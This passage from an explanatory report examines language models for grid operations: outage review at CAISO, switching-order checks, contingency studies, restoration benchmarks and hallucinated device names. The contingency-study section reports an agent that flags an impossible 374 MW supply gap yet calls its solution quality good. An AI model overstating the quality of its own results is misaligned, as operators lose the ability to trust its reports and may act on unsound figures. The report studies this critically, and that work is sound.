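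Khuhro's account comes from the vendor, but it reports a talk by Gopakumar Gopinathan of CAISO. CAISO's own documents describe the project more cautiously. Elliot Mainzer, CAISO's chief executive, still called it a pilot at the end of 2025 in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (2025). On 20 May 2026, slides from CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) said staff were "testing" a new AI tool that monitors next-day capacity. The slides don't name the tool, but it sounds like the capacity map that Khuhro lists as live. CAISO most likely introduced the parts of Genie one at a time, so "in production" may not mean the same thing for each part.

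### Speed and errors

According to Khuhro, CAISO, as reliability coordinator, processes more than 500 new outage requests for generation and 200 for transmission each day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Analysts across several teams spend a total of around 40 hours a day reviewing the requests. Each night, Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes.

The analysts' 40 hours average roughly 3.4 minutes for each of the 700 requests, but several teams may look at the same request, and a line outage that needs new limits takes far longer than a routine generator outage. Genie spends less than a second on each request. Staff still have to read its report and investigate what it flags, so Genie doesn't save all 40 hours, and Khuhro doesn't say how many it does save.

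Neither Khuhro's account nor CAISO's documents give an error rate. If Genie mishandled 1% of 700 daily requests, it would make seven errors a day, or about 2,500 a year. Some would be false flags, which would take up a few minutes of an analyst's time. A missed problem is more serious, though staff can still catch it in the network study or the nightly verification. If reviewers caught nine out of ten errors, they would miss about five a week.

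That estimate depends on reviewers still looking for problems that Genie hasn't flagged. At the panel, someone asked how to test whether a model misses critical events, and the answers included comparing it with established methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. But with 3.4 minutes per request, reviewers have a strong incentive to read the flagged requests closely and skim the rest.

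The first planned measure of success could make this worse. Thakur told Latitude Media that the project would first measure whether Genie reduced the total time staff spend on reviews. A team that accepted every report without reading it would score best on that measure. CAISO was still working out how long a review took without Genie. Gopinathan and colleagues also planned to evaluate accuracy, response time, ease of use and grounding (whether the sources support an answer), and listed an evaluation report as a deliverable. Such a report would be the best evidence on whether Genie works, but CAISO doesn't appear to have published one.

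CAISO could estimate how often Genie misses problems by having analysts review a random sample of 300 requests that Genie had not flagged, without seeing its report. If they found no missed problems, CAISO could be about 95% confident that Genie missed problems in fewer than 1% of unflagged requests. At 3.4 minutes per request, the review would take 17 hours.

### Looking up procedures

Khuhro reports that with Genie, looking up a procedure or a single-line diagram takes seconds instead of minutes. Thakur gives the example of an operator who has to find the three relevant documents among hundreds, and the right paragraphs within them. CAISO has the same problem with documents it receives. In its outage procedure, it tells utilities not to submit operating plans of more than 100 pages without pointing to the steps that apply.

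Genie's citations let the operator check an answer, but only against the version of a procedure that Genie found, which may be out of date. For example, CAISO released version 4.1 of its procedure for reviewing next-day outages on 23 April 2026. Its *Notification of revised RC West operating procedure RC0320* (2026) announced a new list of equipment outages that need approval before they start. For these outages, the utility must get verbal approval from CAISO's operator within the 30 minutes before the work begins.

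If an assistant's search index still contained the 2024 version, an operator who asked "What approvals do we need before we start?" could get an accurate quotation and a real citation, but no mention of the call. CAISO warns on every page of its procedures that a downloaded copy is "uncontrolled", meaning that nobody guarantees it is current, and a search index is a collection of such copies.

Some revisions matter less. CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedure RC0630* (2024) describes an update to the outage coordination procedure that mainly restored a missing cross-reference. But the assistant can't determine whether a revision it has missed is minor or important. It should show the procedure's version number and effective date beside each answer, and CAISO should rebuild the index whenever it issues a notice.

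### Who writes and carries out a switching order

After the outage is approved, the line is still live, and the utility needs a switching order to take it out of service. Practices vary, but typically a system operator or a specialist writes the order using the approved request and the single-line diagram, and a second qualified person checks it. On the day of the outage, the system operator on shift issues the steps, opens remotely controlled breakers through SCADA and instructs a worker at the substation to operate the other switches. In China, one person usually carries out each step of an operation ticket while another watches.

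The second check is most useful when the checker starts from the diagram rather than the draft. If the writer makes a mistake in one order out of 100, and an independent checker misses one mistake in ten, then one order in 1,000 goes out with a mistake. A checker who only reads the draft to see whether it looks reasonable will miss many more mistakes.

Several protections remain after someone approves the order. A mechanical or electrical interlock stops a switch from moving unless other switches are in the right position. Locks and tags protect open switches. A tag shows who is relying on the switch staying open, and nobody may close it until that person gives permission. The EMS displays a matching tag and blocks remote commands to the device.

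The system operator also reads each step aloud, the field worker repeats it, and the system operator confirms it before anyone operates the equipment. A NERC standard covers this exchange. Repeating the step catches a misheard device number, but it doesn't catch a wrong number in the order itself, because both people will read that number as written.

### An order for the Alder–Birch line

The example uses a simple line with one breaker and one disconnector at each end. A breaker can interrupt a large current, but its contacts are hidden inside the equipment. A disconnector leaves a visible gap in the circuit but can't safely interrupt the current in a loaded line. The breaker and disconnector are A10 and A12 at Alder, and B10 and B12 at Birch.

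| Step | Place | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Open breaker A10 |
| 2 | Birch | Open breaker B10 |
| 3 | Alder | Check that A10 is open, then open, lock and tag disconnector A12 |
| 4 | Birch | Check that B10 is open, then open, lock and tag disconnector B12 |
| 5 | Alder | Test the line for voltage, then connect it to ground |
| 6 | Birch | Test the line for voltage, then connect it to ground |
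| 7 | Control room | Tell the crew leader that the line is isolated and grounded, and log the time |

The breakers open first because they can interrupt the current. The disconnectors open next to protect the crew in case a breaker closes by accident or fails internally. The voltage tests can reveal a line that is still live. The grounds protect the crew if someone energises the line by mistake, because current flows to ground and protective relays should trip the source.

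To return the line to service, the crew leader first confirms that all workers and their grounds are clear. Workers then remove the remaining grounds and tags before closing the disconnectors. The breakers close last. If anyone forgets a ground, closing the breaker causes a short circuit.

A real order can be much longer and may include steps that adjust protective relays or move customers to another supply. On a long line, the sequence in which the two breakers open can also matter, because voltage rises at the open end while the other end is still connected.

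### A wrong sequence and a wrong name

Suppose a language model drafts this order but puts step 3 before step 1 and leaves out the instruction to check A10. A worker who followed it would open disconnector A12 while the line was carrying power. An arc would form across the gap, which could destroy the disconnector and injure the worker.

A simple rule checker catches this. It stores the position of every device and updates the positions as it works through each step of the order. One of its rules is that a disconnector may move only when its breaker is open. When the checker reaches A12, it has A10 recorded as closed, so it rejects the order and identifies the step. It gives the same result every time. Even if the checker failed, an interlock at Alder might stop the disconnector from moving.

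Now suppose the sequence is right, but step 4 says B21 instead of B12. B21 is a disconnector in the next bay at Birch, on the line to a third substation, Cedar. The Birch–Cedar line is out of service that day, with its breaker open. The checker finds B21 in the equipment list, confirms that its breaker is open and accepts the step. An interlock would also allow B21 to move because the breaker is open.

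At Birch, only breaker B10 separates the crew from the live grid. Disconnector B12 is still closed, and the tag is on B21. The voltage test doesn't reveal the mistake, because B10 is open and the line is dead. But B10 has no tag, so another operator could close it remotely. If that happened, the grounds should make the relays trip within a fraction of a second, but the crew could already have received a fatal shock by then.

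The worker at Birch might still notice in time and ask why the order includes a switch with a Birch–Cedar label. If Birch has a permanent ground switch interlocked with B12, the ground switch will not close at step 6. With portable grounds, nothing physically stops the worker from continuing.

A better checker would use the grid model to find every switch that has to be open. It starts at the place where the crew will work and follows the circuit in each direction until it reaches a disconnector. For this line, it finds A12 and B12. The order opens and tags A12 and B21, so the checker reports that B12 is missing and B21 doesn't belong. The checker could also compare the order with the switching boundaries in the outage request. The request is a useful second source only if a person entered the boundaries, because a language model that wrote both documents could make the same mistake in both.

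Tracing the circuit has limits too. If the grid model omits a connection that a crew built last month, the checker won't look for the switch that isolates it. If the language model chose the wrong line, it may write a correct order for that line while the crew climbs a tower on another one. Somebody has to compare the order with the place where the crew will be working.

### Language models that read, draft or check orders

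Chinese researchers have published the most specific results, though few of these results measure whether a drafted order is correct. Lai and colleagues tested their robot system on 800 real operation tickets from 220 and 500 kilovolt substations. The language model only interprets existing tickets. The software estimates how reliable each interpretation is, based on whether repeated answers agree, the model's attention patterns and its past accuracy. Depending on that estimate, the robot works by itself, works under supervision, asks for confirmation at each step or hands over to an expert.

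The system understood 95.8% of the tickets correctly, carried out 92.4% successfully and identified 94.5% of the risks. The researchers got worse results from language models alone and from traditional expert systems. If the execution figure covers all 800 tickets, about 61 failed. The type of failure matters more than the number, because stopping when unsure is safe for a robot and operating the wrong switch is not. The confidence estimate may not help with an error like B21, because a model that consistently misreads a device name will look reliable.

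*Large Model-Driven Task Generation and Multidimensional Verification for Power Grid Operation* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses drafting more directly. The work comes from the Dongguan branch of Guangdong Power Grid and a control systems company. A rule engine first decides whether an operation is feasible. A large model trained on past grid data and dispatch records then generates the task, and software checks the result against electrical measurements, stability limits, the network layout and the operating rules. The network layout check is the one that could catch B21.

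The paper's reported accuracy of 94.35% measures how well the system recognises features in grid data, not how many switching orders are correct. The reported response time of 8.2 milliseconds probably measures another part of the system, because a typical language model would take much longer to write a switching order. The design is sensible, but neither figure shows how many wrong orders it would let through.

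Cheng and colleagues use a language model to check proposed dispatch operations. Their method converts the operations into questions and retrieves the regulations that apply, so that the model can judge whether each operation complies. When a regulation changes, staff can update the document collection without retraining the model. The method averaged 90% accuracy across regulations from several countries and reached 93% on the Italian Grid Code. Each query took 5.6 to 7.0 seconds.

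That is fast enough for planned work, since checking all seven steps of the Alder–Birch order separately would take less than a minute. But if each check were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all seven would be right in only 48% of orders. A rule checker should therefore handle any rule that engineers can write as code, such as the one about breakers and disconnectors. A language model is more useful for rules that depend on judgement or change often.

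In China, crews also need a work ticket, which authorises the job and lists the safety measures. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write in *A knowledge graph and large language model based approach to security measure* that workers mostly fill in these measures by hand from experience, which leads to inconsistencies. Their method combines a language model with a knowledge graph. A Chinese patent application, *Large-model-based auxiliary ticket handling method, equipment and medium for electric power system*, describes a method for use when an operator permits work to begin. A language model extracts the safety measures from the tickets, and software looks for conflicts between them. For example, one crew might need B12 to stay open while another plans to close it for a test. The application gives no accuracy figure.

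### Templates, rules and language models

Utilities can produce switching orders automatically without a language model. The simplest way is to use a template. A program takes the standard steps for a line outage and fills in A10, A12, B10 and B12 from a table. A rule-based generator traces the circuit to find the isolation points, then arranges the steps so that none breaks a rule. *Research and Application of Intelligent Anti-Misoperation Technology for Substation Switching Operation* presents a more advanced version, which combines a knowledge graph of equipment and safety rules with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to find the best permitted sequence.

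| | Template | Rule-based generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A standard job and a table of devices | A grid model and the equipment to isolate | Requests, notes and diagrams in text form |
| Same order each time | Yes | Usually | Not guaranteed |
| New type of job | Someone writes another template | Works if the existing rules cover it | Can attempt it without new programming |
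| Typical error | The template doesn't fit the substation | The grid model or a rule is wrong | A plausible step is missing or names the wrong device |

For a routine line outage, a template or a rule-based generator is a better choice than a language model. The steps are well known, and engineers can test the program on every line in the grid before anyone uses it. A language model would have to be extremely accurate to do as well. If it got each device name right 99% of the time, with independent errors, all the names in a 50-name order would be correct only 61% of the time.

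When a language model drafts a switching order, the person who used to write it checks the draft instead, so two people may no longer work out the order separately from the diagram. The utility could prevent this by asking the checker to list the isolation points before opening the draft. The checker would probably include B12 in that list, which would take a minute or two to write for a simple line.

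The language model can contribute more by reading the notes that templates don't use. Suppose the Alder–Birch request includes a note that the crew will use a crane close to another live line. If the crane touched that line, automatic reclosing would re-energise it about a second later, while the crew was still in danger. A template for the Alder–Birch line has no step for this, but a language model could find the note and suggest that the planner block reclosing on the other line. The planner would add the step, and the rule checker would test the complete order. If the model missed the note, the order would be no worse than the template's, and a planner who had read the request could still add the step.

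## Responding to faults and restoring supply

After a fault, automatic equipment acts in the first second without operator input. Operators then have minutes to respond, whereas people who review planned outages may have days to catch a mistake. Operators find out what failed, study what could fail next, choose a corrective action, restore any lost supply and keep crews and customers informed. Researchers have tried language models for most of these steps, nearly always on small test networks.

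### How much time each step allows

Relays and breakers can disconnect a short circuit within a tenth of a second. If a large power station trips and the frequency falls, other relays cut off customers who have agreed to this in advance. *X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025) quotes the ERCOT rule that these relays may wait no more than 20 cycles of the alternating current, or a third of a second. A language model can't begin an answer in that time.

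The later steps are slower. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tests how well language models restore supply on distribution networks. It assumes that a remote-controlled switch takes one minute to operate and a crew needs 45 minutes to inspect a location.

| Step | Typical time | Can a language model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the fault | A tenth of a second | No |
| Stop a fall in frequency | A third of a second for the Texas relays | No |
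| Reclose the line automatically | About a second | No |
| Relieve an overload | 15 minutes in Switzerland in 2003 | Yes, if it answers within a minute or two |
| Make the grid secure against the next failure | 30 minutes under NERC's policies in 2003 | Yes |
| Restore a distribution line | One minute per remote switch, 45 minutes per inspection | Yes |
| Restart a grid from nothing | 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain in 2025 | Yes, if it still has power and data |

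In published tests, the research agents GridMind and Grid-Agent took roughly 6 to 93 seconds, depending on the task and the language model. That is fast enough for an overload with a 15-minute limit, but too slow to help once a cascade has started, since the collapse in Spain and Portugal took only about 90 seconds.

### Diagnosing the fault

Suppose the Alder–Birch line trips in a storm and automatic reclosing fails. After sorting the alarms, the operator has to decide whether to try the line again. Lightning often leaves a line undamaged, but a fault caused by a fallen tree or a broken conductor remains until someone fixes it.

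The evidence is spread across several systems. The relays estimate that the fault is 12 kilometres from Alder, a lightning detection service recorded a strike near there, and a procedure sets out when operators may re-energise a line. An assistant can collect all this in seconds, which is roughly the purpose of Zhou and colleagues' line fault assistant at State Grid. However, an assistant may base its diagnosis on only the most striking evidence. The lightning strike suggests a harmless fault, but the failed reclosing suggests that something is still touching the line. If the assistant mentions only the lightning, the operator could re-energise a conductor lying on the ground.

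### Studying what could fail next

The EMS repeatedly runs contingency analysis on the current grid. To find out what would happen after a further change, an operator has to set up a study. Several research agents are designed to make this as easy as typing a question.

Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, asked their agent for the five most critical lines in a standard 118-node test network. They ran it with six language models, which took between 25 and 93 seconds to answer. Five models returned the same lines and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini returned a slightly different set and a worst overload of 165%.

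Jin and colleagues attribute the disagreement among the six models to their architecture and training, and say they had no reference answer for this task. But a program could provide one by simulating every line outage and sorting the results by any agreed measure of severity. All six models used the same solver, so the disagreement probably comes from which cases each model ran or how it ranked them. An operator would see only one of these answers and couldn't know that the other five models disagreed with it.

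In a separate demonstration, the agent reported 3,868 MW of generation for 4,242 MW of demand, which no real grid could sustain. It pointed out the 374 MW gap and suggested what to check, but still described the solution quality as good. Software should withhold such a result, because an operator in a hurry may not read as far as the warning.

Wen and Chen ran 11 queries 30 times each on X-GridAgent and report that it answered correctly every time. The queries ranged from looking up a voltage limit to comparing the cost of running a grid in three scenarios. When one scenario doubled all demand, the optimiser found no solution, and the agent correctly reported that it had no reliable figures. The largest network was a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 nodes, but the contingency queries used the same 118-node network as GridMind. Wen and Chen give no response times.

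*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) offers a small independent check on X-GridAgent's result. Its own agent also calculated power losses of 43.64 MW in a 39-node network.

Even a correct answer can mislead if the question is too narrow. Wen and Chen used one query to find the five most heavily loaded lines and test the loss of each. The worst result was a voltage of 0.939 of nominal, just below the limit of 0.94. They used another query to test the loss of line 171, which wasn't among the five, and a voltage fell to 0.929. An operator who ran only the first query would have missed the more serious failure.

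The two systems' results are also hard to reconcile. GridMind's list of critical lines includes lines 6, 7 and 171, but X-GridAgent found no overloads after the loss of any of these. GridMind's 137% figure may come from one of the other two lines on its list, or the two systems may have assumed different ratings or generator outputs. An assistant needs to show such assumptions beside its answer.

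*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder search, for the worst cases in which two lines or transformers fail at once. Some of the same researchers also built the assistant for the Greek grid. The 39-node test network has 46 lines and transformers, which make 1,035 possible pairs. Each method had to find the 20 worst pairs by simulating at most 80.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found |
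|---|---|
| Try the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 could have matched the simple rule, because one of its tools produced the same ranking. The model's results also varied widely between operating conditions. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report, so only 2% counted. The limit of 80 is artificial on such a small network, where a program can simulate every pair. A grid with 3,000 lines has about 4.5 million pairs, so choosing which ones to simulate matters much more there.

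Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, combined eight published task sets into a suite of 519 tasks. Their company's agent scored highest and was the fastest. They replayed each agent's tool calls to check the work behind its answers, which is a good safeguard against lucky guesses. However, developers who test their own product still choose which agents to compare it with and the test settings.

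### Choosing a corrective action

Grid operators were interested in assistants for this step before language models became popular. Researchers at the French operator RTE argued against a fully autonomous grid and proposed an assistant that would combine separate control room applications in one interface. RTE also launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which software has to keep a simulated grid running. According to Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), competing agents received data on the flow on every line, how the grid was connected and its expected state over the next hour.

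In the MIT thesis *Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models*, Ravichandran (2025) tested language models on L2RPN, some with tools and some without. The models did better when a scenario called for exploring different actions, and struggled in steady operation. One possible reason is that a stable grid often needs no action, while a model asked for advice tends to give some. Limited computing power restricted the choice of model and the length of the scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading model could do now.

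*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed a workflow that later systems resemble. The operator asks a question while live data arrive from SCADA, the state estimator and contingency analysis. The language model drafts several options, and a digital twin simulates them before the operator sees any. The operator can then add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and the digital twin reruns the simulations. Software removes any options that would cause a major disruption, and the operator chooses from the rest.

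Choi and colleagues didn't test this workflow on a fault. They reported a result only for matching equipment names between the EMS and the separate grid model used for planning. A language model did this within a minute, compared with several weeks by hand, and a simulation based on the matched data gave nearly the same power flows as the EMS. This is useful because the quality of a digital twin depends on how closely it matches the real grid.

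#### A two-step overload

Suppose Alder–Birch is again one of three identical 100 MW lines. When it trips, the other two carry 120 MW each, which they can withstand for 15 minutes.

The language model proposes raising the output of a power station on the Birch side by 40 MW and lowering output on the Alder side by the same amount. The solver calculates 100 MW on each line, so the overload is gone. But the solver's N-1 test fails, because losing either line would put 200 MW on the other. The model then proposes shifting another 100 MW. Each line now carries 50 MW, and either could carry the full 100 MW alone, so the test passes.

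The solver has checked the grid after each shift, but not how long the shifts take. If the station near Birch can raise its output by 5 MW a minute, the first shift takes 8 minutes and the second 20. The first shift therefore leaves 7 of the original 15 minutes for noticing the overload, running the study and telephoning the station. A study that took 93 seconds would use more than a fifth of those 7 minutes. If the model chose a station that gains only 2 MW a minute, the first shift would take 20 minutes and finish too late, but the power flow results would be the same.

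Suppose a crew found a damaged joint last month and engineers lowered one line's rating to 80 MW, but nobody updated the grid model. After the first shift, this line carries 25% more than its true limit. After the second, the line is safe only until the other one trips. The correct total is 80 MW, not 100. Neither the language model nor the solver can detect the error, because both use the same wrong rating. Asking a second language model to check the first wouldn't help either.

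A wrong breaker position is easier to catch than a wrong line rating. If the grid model shows a line in service that is actually open, the calculated flows won't match the SCADA measurements, and software can compare the two before it runs a study. A wrong rating doesn't change the flows, so the only clue may be a sentence in the maintenance log. A language model would be well suited to searching the log for every line that is about to carry more load.

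#### Letting agents try again

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) automates this cycle of proposing and checking. One agent plans a set of actions, another program applies them to a copy of the grid model, and a validator runs the power flow again. If the result is no better, the software undoes the actions and the planner tries again.

The tests used three networks of 14 to 69 nodes, in scenarios with up to 29 simultaneous problems such as overloads and low voltages. Four of the six language models solved every scenario. The two smallest solved 63% and 44%. The fastest model took under 6 seconds on average, and the larger ones took more than 16.

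These success rates are too optimistic for a control room, because the agent could decide where to place batteries as well as how to use them. Operators cannot install a battery at the right substation during an emergency, and most of the models favoured batteries and switching over disconnecting customers. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with a conventional optimiser to future work.

### Opening lines during wildfire shutoffs

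Chehade and Zhu's research offers a closer look at the relationship between a language model and an optimiser. When a utility switches off lines to avoid starting wildfires, power shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them. Switching off another line can sometimes relieve the overload.

Suppose two lines connect a power station to a town. The first has half the impedance of the second, so it carries two-thirds of the power, but its rating is only 60 MW. The second has a rating of 160 MW. Together they can deliver 90 MW before the first line overloads. With the first line open, the second can deliver 160 MW, but the town then depends on a single line.

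Chehade and Zhu allowed up to three extra line openings on the 118-node test network, which has 186 lines. That makes up to about a million combinations. They trained GPT-4.1 mini to choose among them in stages.

1. An optimiser solved 200 shutoff scenarios, some for training and the rest for testing. It minimised the cost of generation plus a penalty for every megawatt of demand that customers lost. To keep the problem manageable, it used a simplified power flow that ignores voltage.
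2. The language model learned to imitate the optimiser. It received a text summary of each scenario and had to reproduce the optimiser's answer in a strict format, such as `open(S6:135)` for line 135 in corridor 6.
3. The trained model proposed several plans for each scenario, and a full power flow calculated the voltages. From these results the researchers built 440 pairs of a better and a worse plan, and trained the model to prefer the better one. This method is called direct preference optimisation.
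4. When the model is in use, it can produce several plans, and software picks the best one that passes the checks. If none passes, the default is to open nothing.

The comparison included a small conventional neural network trained on the same optimiser answers.

| Method | Cost in the simplified calculation | Full power flow fails | Typical voltage deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini without training | Higher | 50% of scenarios | Not compared |
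| After imitating the optimiser | Lower | Under 10% | Higher |
| After voltage training as well | About the same | Under 10% | Lowest |
| Small neural network | Low, with more very expensive plans | Least often | Higher |

Training clearly helped. Before it, half of the plans led to a grid state for which the full power flow calculation found no solution. The voltage training also improved the median result, although some scenarios remained bad with every method. The voltage score adds up every deviation from the nominal value, including harmless ones, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer voltages outside their limits.

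The results give less evidence about whether the language model can replace the optimiser. Chehade and Zhu don't report how much more its plans cost than the optimiser's, how long it takes to answer or how much the fourth stage adds. The missing response times matter most because speed is the main reason to train a model to imitate an optimiser. Even a perfect imitation could only equal the optimiser on the optimiser's own measure of cost.

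The text summary also omits demand and line ratings. It shows which lines are out, but not how hot the day is, which affects both. An optimiser would use the day's figures for demand and ratings. Neither the optimiser nor the language model has to produce a plan that passes an N-1 test, so either might recommend one that leaves a town supplied by a single line.

### When an optimiser alone does better

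An optimiser is a better choice than a language model when engineers can specify the goal, the limits and the permitted actions, and the program finishes in time. Redispatch after the loss of one line usually meets these conditions. Many optimisers can also show how far their answer could be from the best possible one, which a language model can't do.

In the test with two simultaneous failures, none of the four language models tried a remedy, although they had a redispatch tool. A fixed script that used the tool reduced the severity of the worst cases by only 7.7%.

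Language models can help more when a power flow calculation finds no solution. The calculation may have started from a poor initial guess, or the grid may really be close to voltage collapse. Engineers then look for the cause by trying one change after another. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on this task, using two test networks with 46 cases each. In every case the network lacked reactive power, and the models could adjust generator voltages, transformer settings and equipment that supplies or absorbs reactive power.

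Agents that could run the solver after each change generally did better than chatbots that had to give all their changes at once. Splitting the work among several agents cost more without reliably improving the results. The benchmark allowed up to 40 minutes per case, and some attempts still ran out of time. That limit suits a planning study but would be too long for most emergencies. The benchmark also counted a case as solved even if some voltages were still outside their normal range, so an operator couldn't simply adopt the result.

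It is sensible to have the language model turn the operator's question into a problem the optimiser can solve, adding any restrictions it finds in the logs. The optimiser then calculates the megawatt values, and the language model explains the answer.

### Restoring supply on distribution lines

When a tree falls on a distribution line, breakers and switches isolate the damaged section. Customers beyond it lose supply even though their own section is intact. Closing a switch to a neighbouring line can restore their supply, but may overload that line or reconnect the fault.

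Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's benchmark contains 800 such cases on simulated networks. The language model receives incomplete measurements, fault indicators and customer call reports, some of which are wrong. It can request an inspection, but if 1,000 customers are without power during a 45-minute wait, 900 kilowatt-hours go undelivered, at the benchmark's assumed 1.2 kilowatts per customer.

The score compares the agent's plan with the best plan found and with doing nothing:

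R = (C − C*) / (C₀ − C*)

C is the energy that customers go without under the agent's plan, with more weight given to commercial and industrial customers. C* is the same figure for the best plan, and C₀ is the figure for doing nothing. A score of 0 means the agent's plan is as good as the best plan, and 1 means it is no better than doing nothing.

All five language models matched the best plan in at least half of their attempts. Their average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.15, where lower is better, but the worst 5% of attempts scored at least 0.81 for every model. With noisy data, the best language model scored 0.089, compared with 0.054 for an idealised version of conventional restoration software and 0.060 for a simple step-by-step rule. All five were small open-weight models, well behind the leading models of late 2026, so a stronger model might close this gap.

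The models also proposed many dangerous actions. A separate program blocked 15,706 of them, and simulations showed that 96.4% would have broken a physical limit. More than half would have overloaded equipment. No unsafe action took effect, but only because of the blocking program.

That program tested each action on the true state of the simulated grid, regardless of the reports. No control room has access to the true state, so a real checker has to rely on measurements and a grid model that may be wrong. The benchmark's "stale" data don't reproduce this problem, because the readings are labelled 45 minutes old but still come from the current state.

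### Restarting a grid from nothing

After a total blackout, most power stations need electricity from outside before they can start. Operators begin a black start with one that doesn't, such as a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator. They use it to energise a line to a larger station, start that station and reconnect customers in small blocks. Each block lowers the frequency, and a long line with little load raises the voltage, so the order of the steps matters. Operators connect the restarted areas to each other once their frequencies and voltages match.

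Cheng and colleagues' GAIA did better than Llama 2, a general-purpose model from 2023, on several measures in a benchmark of dispatch tasks. This suggests that specialised training helps a model answer questions about restoration. It doesn't show that a grid would remain stable during the restoration sequence GAIA proposes. Testing that would require simulating frequency and voltage after every step.

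A plausible restoration plan can fail because one load estimate is wrong. Suppose 200 MW of generation is running and the operators limit each new block of customers to 5% of that, or 10 MW. A district uses 8 MW according to the records, so the assistant recommends reconnecting it. But after ten hours without power in winter, every heater in the district switches on at once, and it draws 16 MW. The frequency drops, and relays may disconnect the district again or trip the only power station running. A checker that uses the same records would approve the plan. Operators can guard against this error by starting with smaller blocks and measuring how much each one draws.

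Black starts are so rare that a model has few real examples to learn from. NERC standards already require operators to have restoration plans, so an assistant may be most useful for keeping track of the plan. It could record which steps the crews have completed and find the next one, over 12 or 16 hours and at least one change of shift. It would have to run on the control room's own computers and backup power, because a blackout can cut the connection to a hosted model.

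### Crews, customers and use in the field

Qihang, the assistant in Jiaxing, is the closest example of field use in fault response, although it may not be a language model. The company reports that Qihang reduced the time staff spend retrieving information by 30% and raised efficiency in critical operations by more than 40%. If a dispatcher spends 5 minutes of a 30-minute response looking for information, a 30% reduction saves 1.5 minutes, or 5% of the total. In that case, most of the reported gain must come from something else, perhaps automated calculations or switching. Neither figure comes from an independent evaluation or measures how often the advice was right.

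In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes an agent that uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane, looks for equipment that could fail and estimates how outages might spread. These outage forecasts could help a utility decide where to send crews the day before a storm, but they are likely to be least accurate for a storm worse than any on record. The published GridMind experiments cover scheduling and contingency analysis but not hurricanes.

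Utilities can also use language models to classify customers' outage messages. A keyword search for "outage" would miss a message such as "Loud bang behind the house, now half the street is dark," but a language model can recognise a power failure and a possible transformer fault. It can also extract the address so that the outage management software can group the message with others from the same part of the network. If the model gets the address wrong, a crew may go to the wrong street. If the customer has a smart meter, its signal can confirm the location.

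The model's most serious mistake would be to classify a report of a fallen wire as an ordinary outage. If 50 of 10,000 messages in a storm mention a fallen wire and the model recognises 96% of those 50, it misses two. A fixed rule should therefore send any message containing words such as "wire", "sparks" or "smoke" to a person, whatever category the model chooses. The rule will produce false alarms, but each takes only a few seconds to read.

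Language models can also draft the replies to customers. The risk is that a draft will include a restoration time that nobody has estimated. Until a crew has inspected the damage, "Your power will be back by 18:00" is a guess, and a family that relies on it may decide not to move someone who depends on medical equipment. The outage management system should supply the time, and the model should write only the words around it. If the system has no estimate yet, the message should say so and tell customers when to expect the next update.

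## How language models go wrong in these tasks

Some errors can happen with any control room software. If a line's rating is cut from 100 MW to 80 MW and nobody enters the change, an optimiser and a language model will both plan for 100 MW. Old measurements, a wrong breaker position in the grid model and a lost communication link also cause errors in every program that depends on them. If a conventional program would produce the same wrong answer from the same inputs, the failure isn't specific to language models, and a better language model won't fix it.

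A language model can make a shared failure harder to see. An energy management system display usually marks a doubtful reading with a colour or a quality flag. If the model reports the reading without that marking, an old value looks as reliable as a fresh one.

Other failures occur even when all the data are correct. Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) measured several of them in *PS-HalluBench*. They wrote 200 power system questions by hand, 40 in each of five categories, and gave them to ten models that had no tools or documents. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them, and agreed on 98%.

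| Task | Correct, all ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a quantity or find the best option | 31% | 60% |
| Identify how a network is connected | 30% | 70% |
| Find violated limits | 22% | 62.5% |
| Judge whether a premise is true | 55% | 87.5% |
| Judge whether there is enough information | 59% | 87.5% |
| All questions | 39% | 73.5% |

The ten-model average is a poor guide to how a leading assistant would perform, because seven of the ten were open-weight models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5.4's score is a better guide, although OpenAI has released stronger models since. The questions were also deliberately difficult. But the scores do show how much an assistant's performance depends on the software around it. Mistral-Nemo answered fewer than a quarter of these questions correctly but completed 94% of its tasks on the Greek grid, where it had tools and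 a permission layer.

### Invented devices, procedures and data fields

A language model writes names that are likely to come next in the text. After B10, B11 and B12, the name B13 is likely even if the substation has no such switch. The model can invent procedure numbers and database columns in the same way. An invented name tends to follow the utility's naming pattern, so only someone who knows the substation well would find it odd.

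Language models answer questions about a network much more accurately when they are given the facts than when they rely on what they retained from training. Chowdhury and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 30 questions about standard test networks without describing the networks, and it got 19 right. When they gave it verified connection data, it got 29 right. On ten further questions that already described the network, the score rose from nine to ten. The typical response time also fell, from 10.4 to 2.5 seconds. A model without data would probably do worse on a real grid, because the test networks appear in many published papers and real grid models are mostly confidential.

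When a model queries the wrong data fields, the mistake is hard to notice because the operator rarely sees the query. *GeoOutageBench* (2026) tested whether three models could turn 48 ambiguous questions about outages and storms into database queries. All three wrote valid syntax, but the best score for choosing the right fields was 0.77 out of 1, on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary fields. If an operator asks which outages started late and the query uses the planned start time instead of the actual one, the database will report no late starts.

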